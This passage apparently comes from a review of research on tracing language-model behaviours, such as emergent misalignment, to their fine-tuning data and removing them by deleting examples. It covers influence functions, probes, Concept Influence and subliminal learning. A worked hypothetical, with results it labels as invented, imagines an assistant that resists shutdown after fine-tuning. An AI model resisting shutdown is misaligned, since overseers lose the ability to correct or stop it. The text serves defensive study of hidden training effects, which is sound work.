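The count of 6,575 is probably too high. Ye and colleagues later found that training on ordinary assistant data was enough to pass their test for some behaviours. They released a second collection with a stricter rule, but when they retrained on 540 of its datasets, only 66% passed again. Most datasets also induced several behaviours, so saying that a dataset "causes" one of them leaves out much of its effect.

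A capable reader would often catch these datasets, which a keyword search for the behaviour would miss. Three language models each read every dataset and tried to identify its target behaviour from the list of eight. All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets, compared with about 67% expected from random guessing. In a smaller test, machine-learning researchers identified the target 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 57% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These readers knew that an effect existed and had a short list of possibilities, so an investigator without either advantage would do worse.

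### Removing the likeliest documents from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested whether developers can remove an unwanted behaviour by finding and deleting the responsible training examples. They started from OLMo 3 after mid-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data its developers had used to make it an assistant. They chose seven behaviours that appeared after fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

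Rosser and Lee used four kinds of method to score every example for its likely contribution to each behaviour. One was EK-FAC, the influence calculation that Grosse and colleagues used, and another was a language model that read each example. The other two used *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. One of these was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise a behaviour from the activations. Rosser and Lee then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of the examples, fine-tuned again, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random.

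For most behaviours, the targeted deletions had no more effect than random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with words like "feelings", yet deleting the highest-scoring 10% didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. Training on coding problems alone produced every behaviour except refusal, though some were weaker. Refusal was also the exception in the deletion tests, where removing the high-scoring examples reduced it. Adding those examples to the coding-only data brought it back.

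There was no prefilter, so prefiltering can't explain these failures. The scoring methods may have been too weak, so Rosser and Lee also tested them on a mixture in which the cause of the harmful behavior was known. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the advice makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete.

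| How the examples were chosen | Share of the risky advice deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Three of the methods clearly work when the cause is a distinct group of examples, so their failure on the broader behaviours is informative. EK-FAC hardly beat random deletion even in that case, so we can learn little from its failure on them.

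Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. The influence may be spread so thinly over the data that no small group of examples matters. Or the model may have learned the behaviours earlier, as parts of an assistant-like character that almost any assistant data brings out. They lean towards the second explanation for most behaviours. OLMo 3's mid-training data already contained assistant conversations, including an earlier collection that developers reused for fine-tuning. Deletion worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee repeated the test on two behaviours with a model that had skipped mid-training.

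Readers objected that the study's title was misleading, and the reply conceded that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. The results therefore don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed biology material from the training data before the model could learn from it. The fine-tuned model was also a rough imitation of the published OLMo 3 assistant. It gave a usable assistant answer in 49% of tests, compared with 98% for the original, and some tests of "behaviours" may have measured only whether the model was acting as an assistant.

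Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training data and saw no drop in the share of answers with bold text. A reader who attempted a quick replication found that the share did drop when the markers were removed from a particular part of the data. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the study. Different test questions could explain that gap, so neither the study's result nor the reader's is secure.

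### Attribution to a behaviour instead of an output

An ordinary influence calculation starts from one output, which contains many things besides the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. The groups of training examples that most influenced that answer concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

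*Concept Influence* replaces the output with a direction in the model's activations. Researchers first find a vector $v$ that represents a trait, for example by training a probe. If $a(x)$ is the vector of activations for a test input $x$, the product $v\cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the trait is active. Putting this in place of the output's probability in the influence formula gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

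For the revenge question, the top groups now concerned criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four fine-tuning sets, each made up half of harmless examples and half of bad ones, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

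The full calculation takes about 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, which is no faster than an ordinary one. A simplification called Vector Filter skips the gradients and scores each training example by $v\cdot a(z)$, which takes 57 seconds for the same number. For a million examples, the full calculation would take about two weeks and Vector Filter about 16 hours. On a real set of assistant conversations, a model trained on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest had the same conversational ability as one trained on everything, and its harmfulness score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the training examples were about subjects far from the trait, as with mathematical mistakes that made a model "evil". The full method worked better in those cases.

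This is an improvement for an investigator studying a behaviour, since the search no longer depends on the wording of one answer. It might also help with subliminal data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing one direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the data nearly eliminated the transfer. However, the four fine-tuning sets contained examples that a careful reader could recognise as bad, so they are weak evidence that the search would work on lists of numbers. Rosser and Lee's probe, which resembles Vector Filter, also failed on most of the broad behaviours.

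### Telling a prefilter miss from a limit of content search

Suppose an assistant resists shutdown in 5% of tests before fine-tuning and 30% afterwards, and a keyword search followed by an influence calculation finds 500 suspect examples. Retraining without them barely lowers the rate. To find out why, the investigator can run the influence calculation on the whole fine-tuning set, without the keyword search, and retrain without the 500 top-ranked examples. The table gives invented results for two possible causes.

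| Examples removed | Resists shutdown, if the keyword stage missed the cause | Resists shutdown, if the cause is not in related examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 500 at random | 29% | 29% |
| 500 found through keywords | 27% | 28% |
| 500 found by the full search | 8% | 28% |
| Everything related to shutdown | 7% | 26% |

In the middle column, the full search finds examples that the keyword stage had discarded, and removing them nearly eliminates the behaviour, so a wider keyword stage would have fixed the problem. In the last column, removing every related example still leaves most of the behaviour, so those examples were not its only cause. They may still have contributed, because several sources can each be enough to produce the same behaviour.

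This test is practical for fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC calculation over 25,000 examples took about two hours on eight GPUs, and retraining used most of their time and budget. Each condition also needs several retraining runs, because a third of the side effects that Ye and colleagues checked did not pass a second time.

A failed removal has other possible explanations. The scoring method may be too weak, which the investigator can check by trying it on a mixture with a planted cause. The starting model may also already have the behaviour, perhaps hidden because the model doesn't yet answer like an assistant. Training it only on unrelated examples shows whether they are enough for the behaviour to appear, as coding problems were for most of the OLMo behaviours.

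If another model wrote the training answers, the investigator can also have a model with a different base answer the same questions, then repeat the training with the new answers. If the behaviour disappears even though the new answers read much the same, something specific to the first model's outputs probably caused it, and searching those outputs by topic would not have found that cause.
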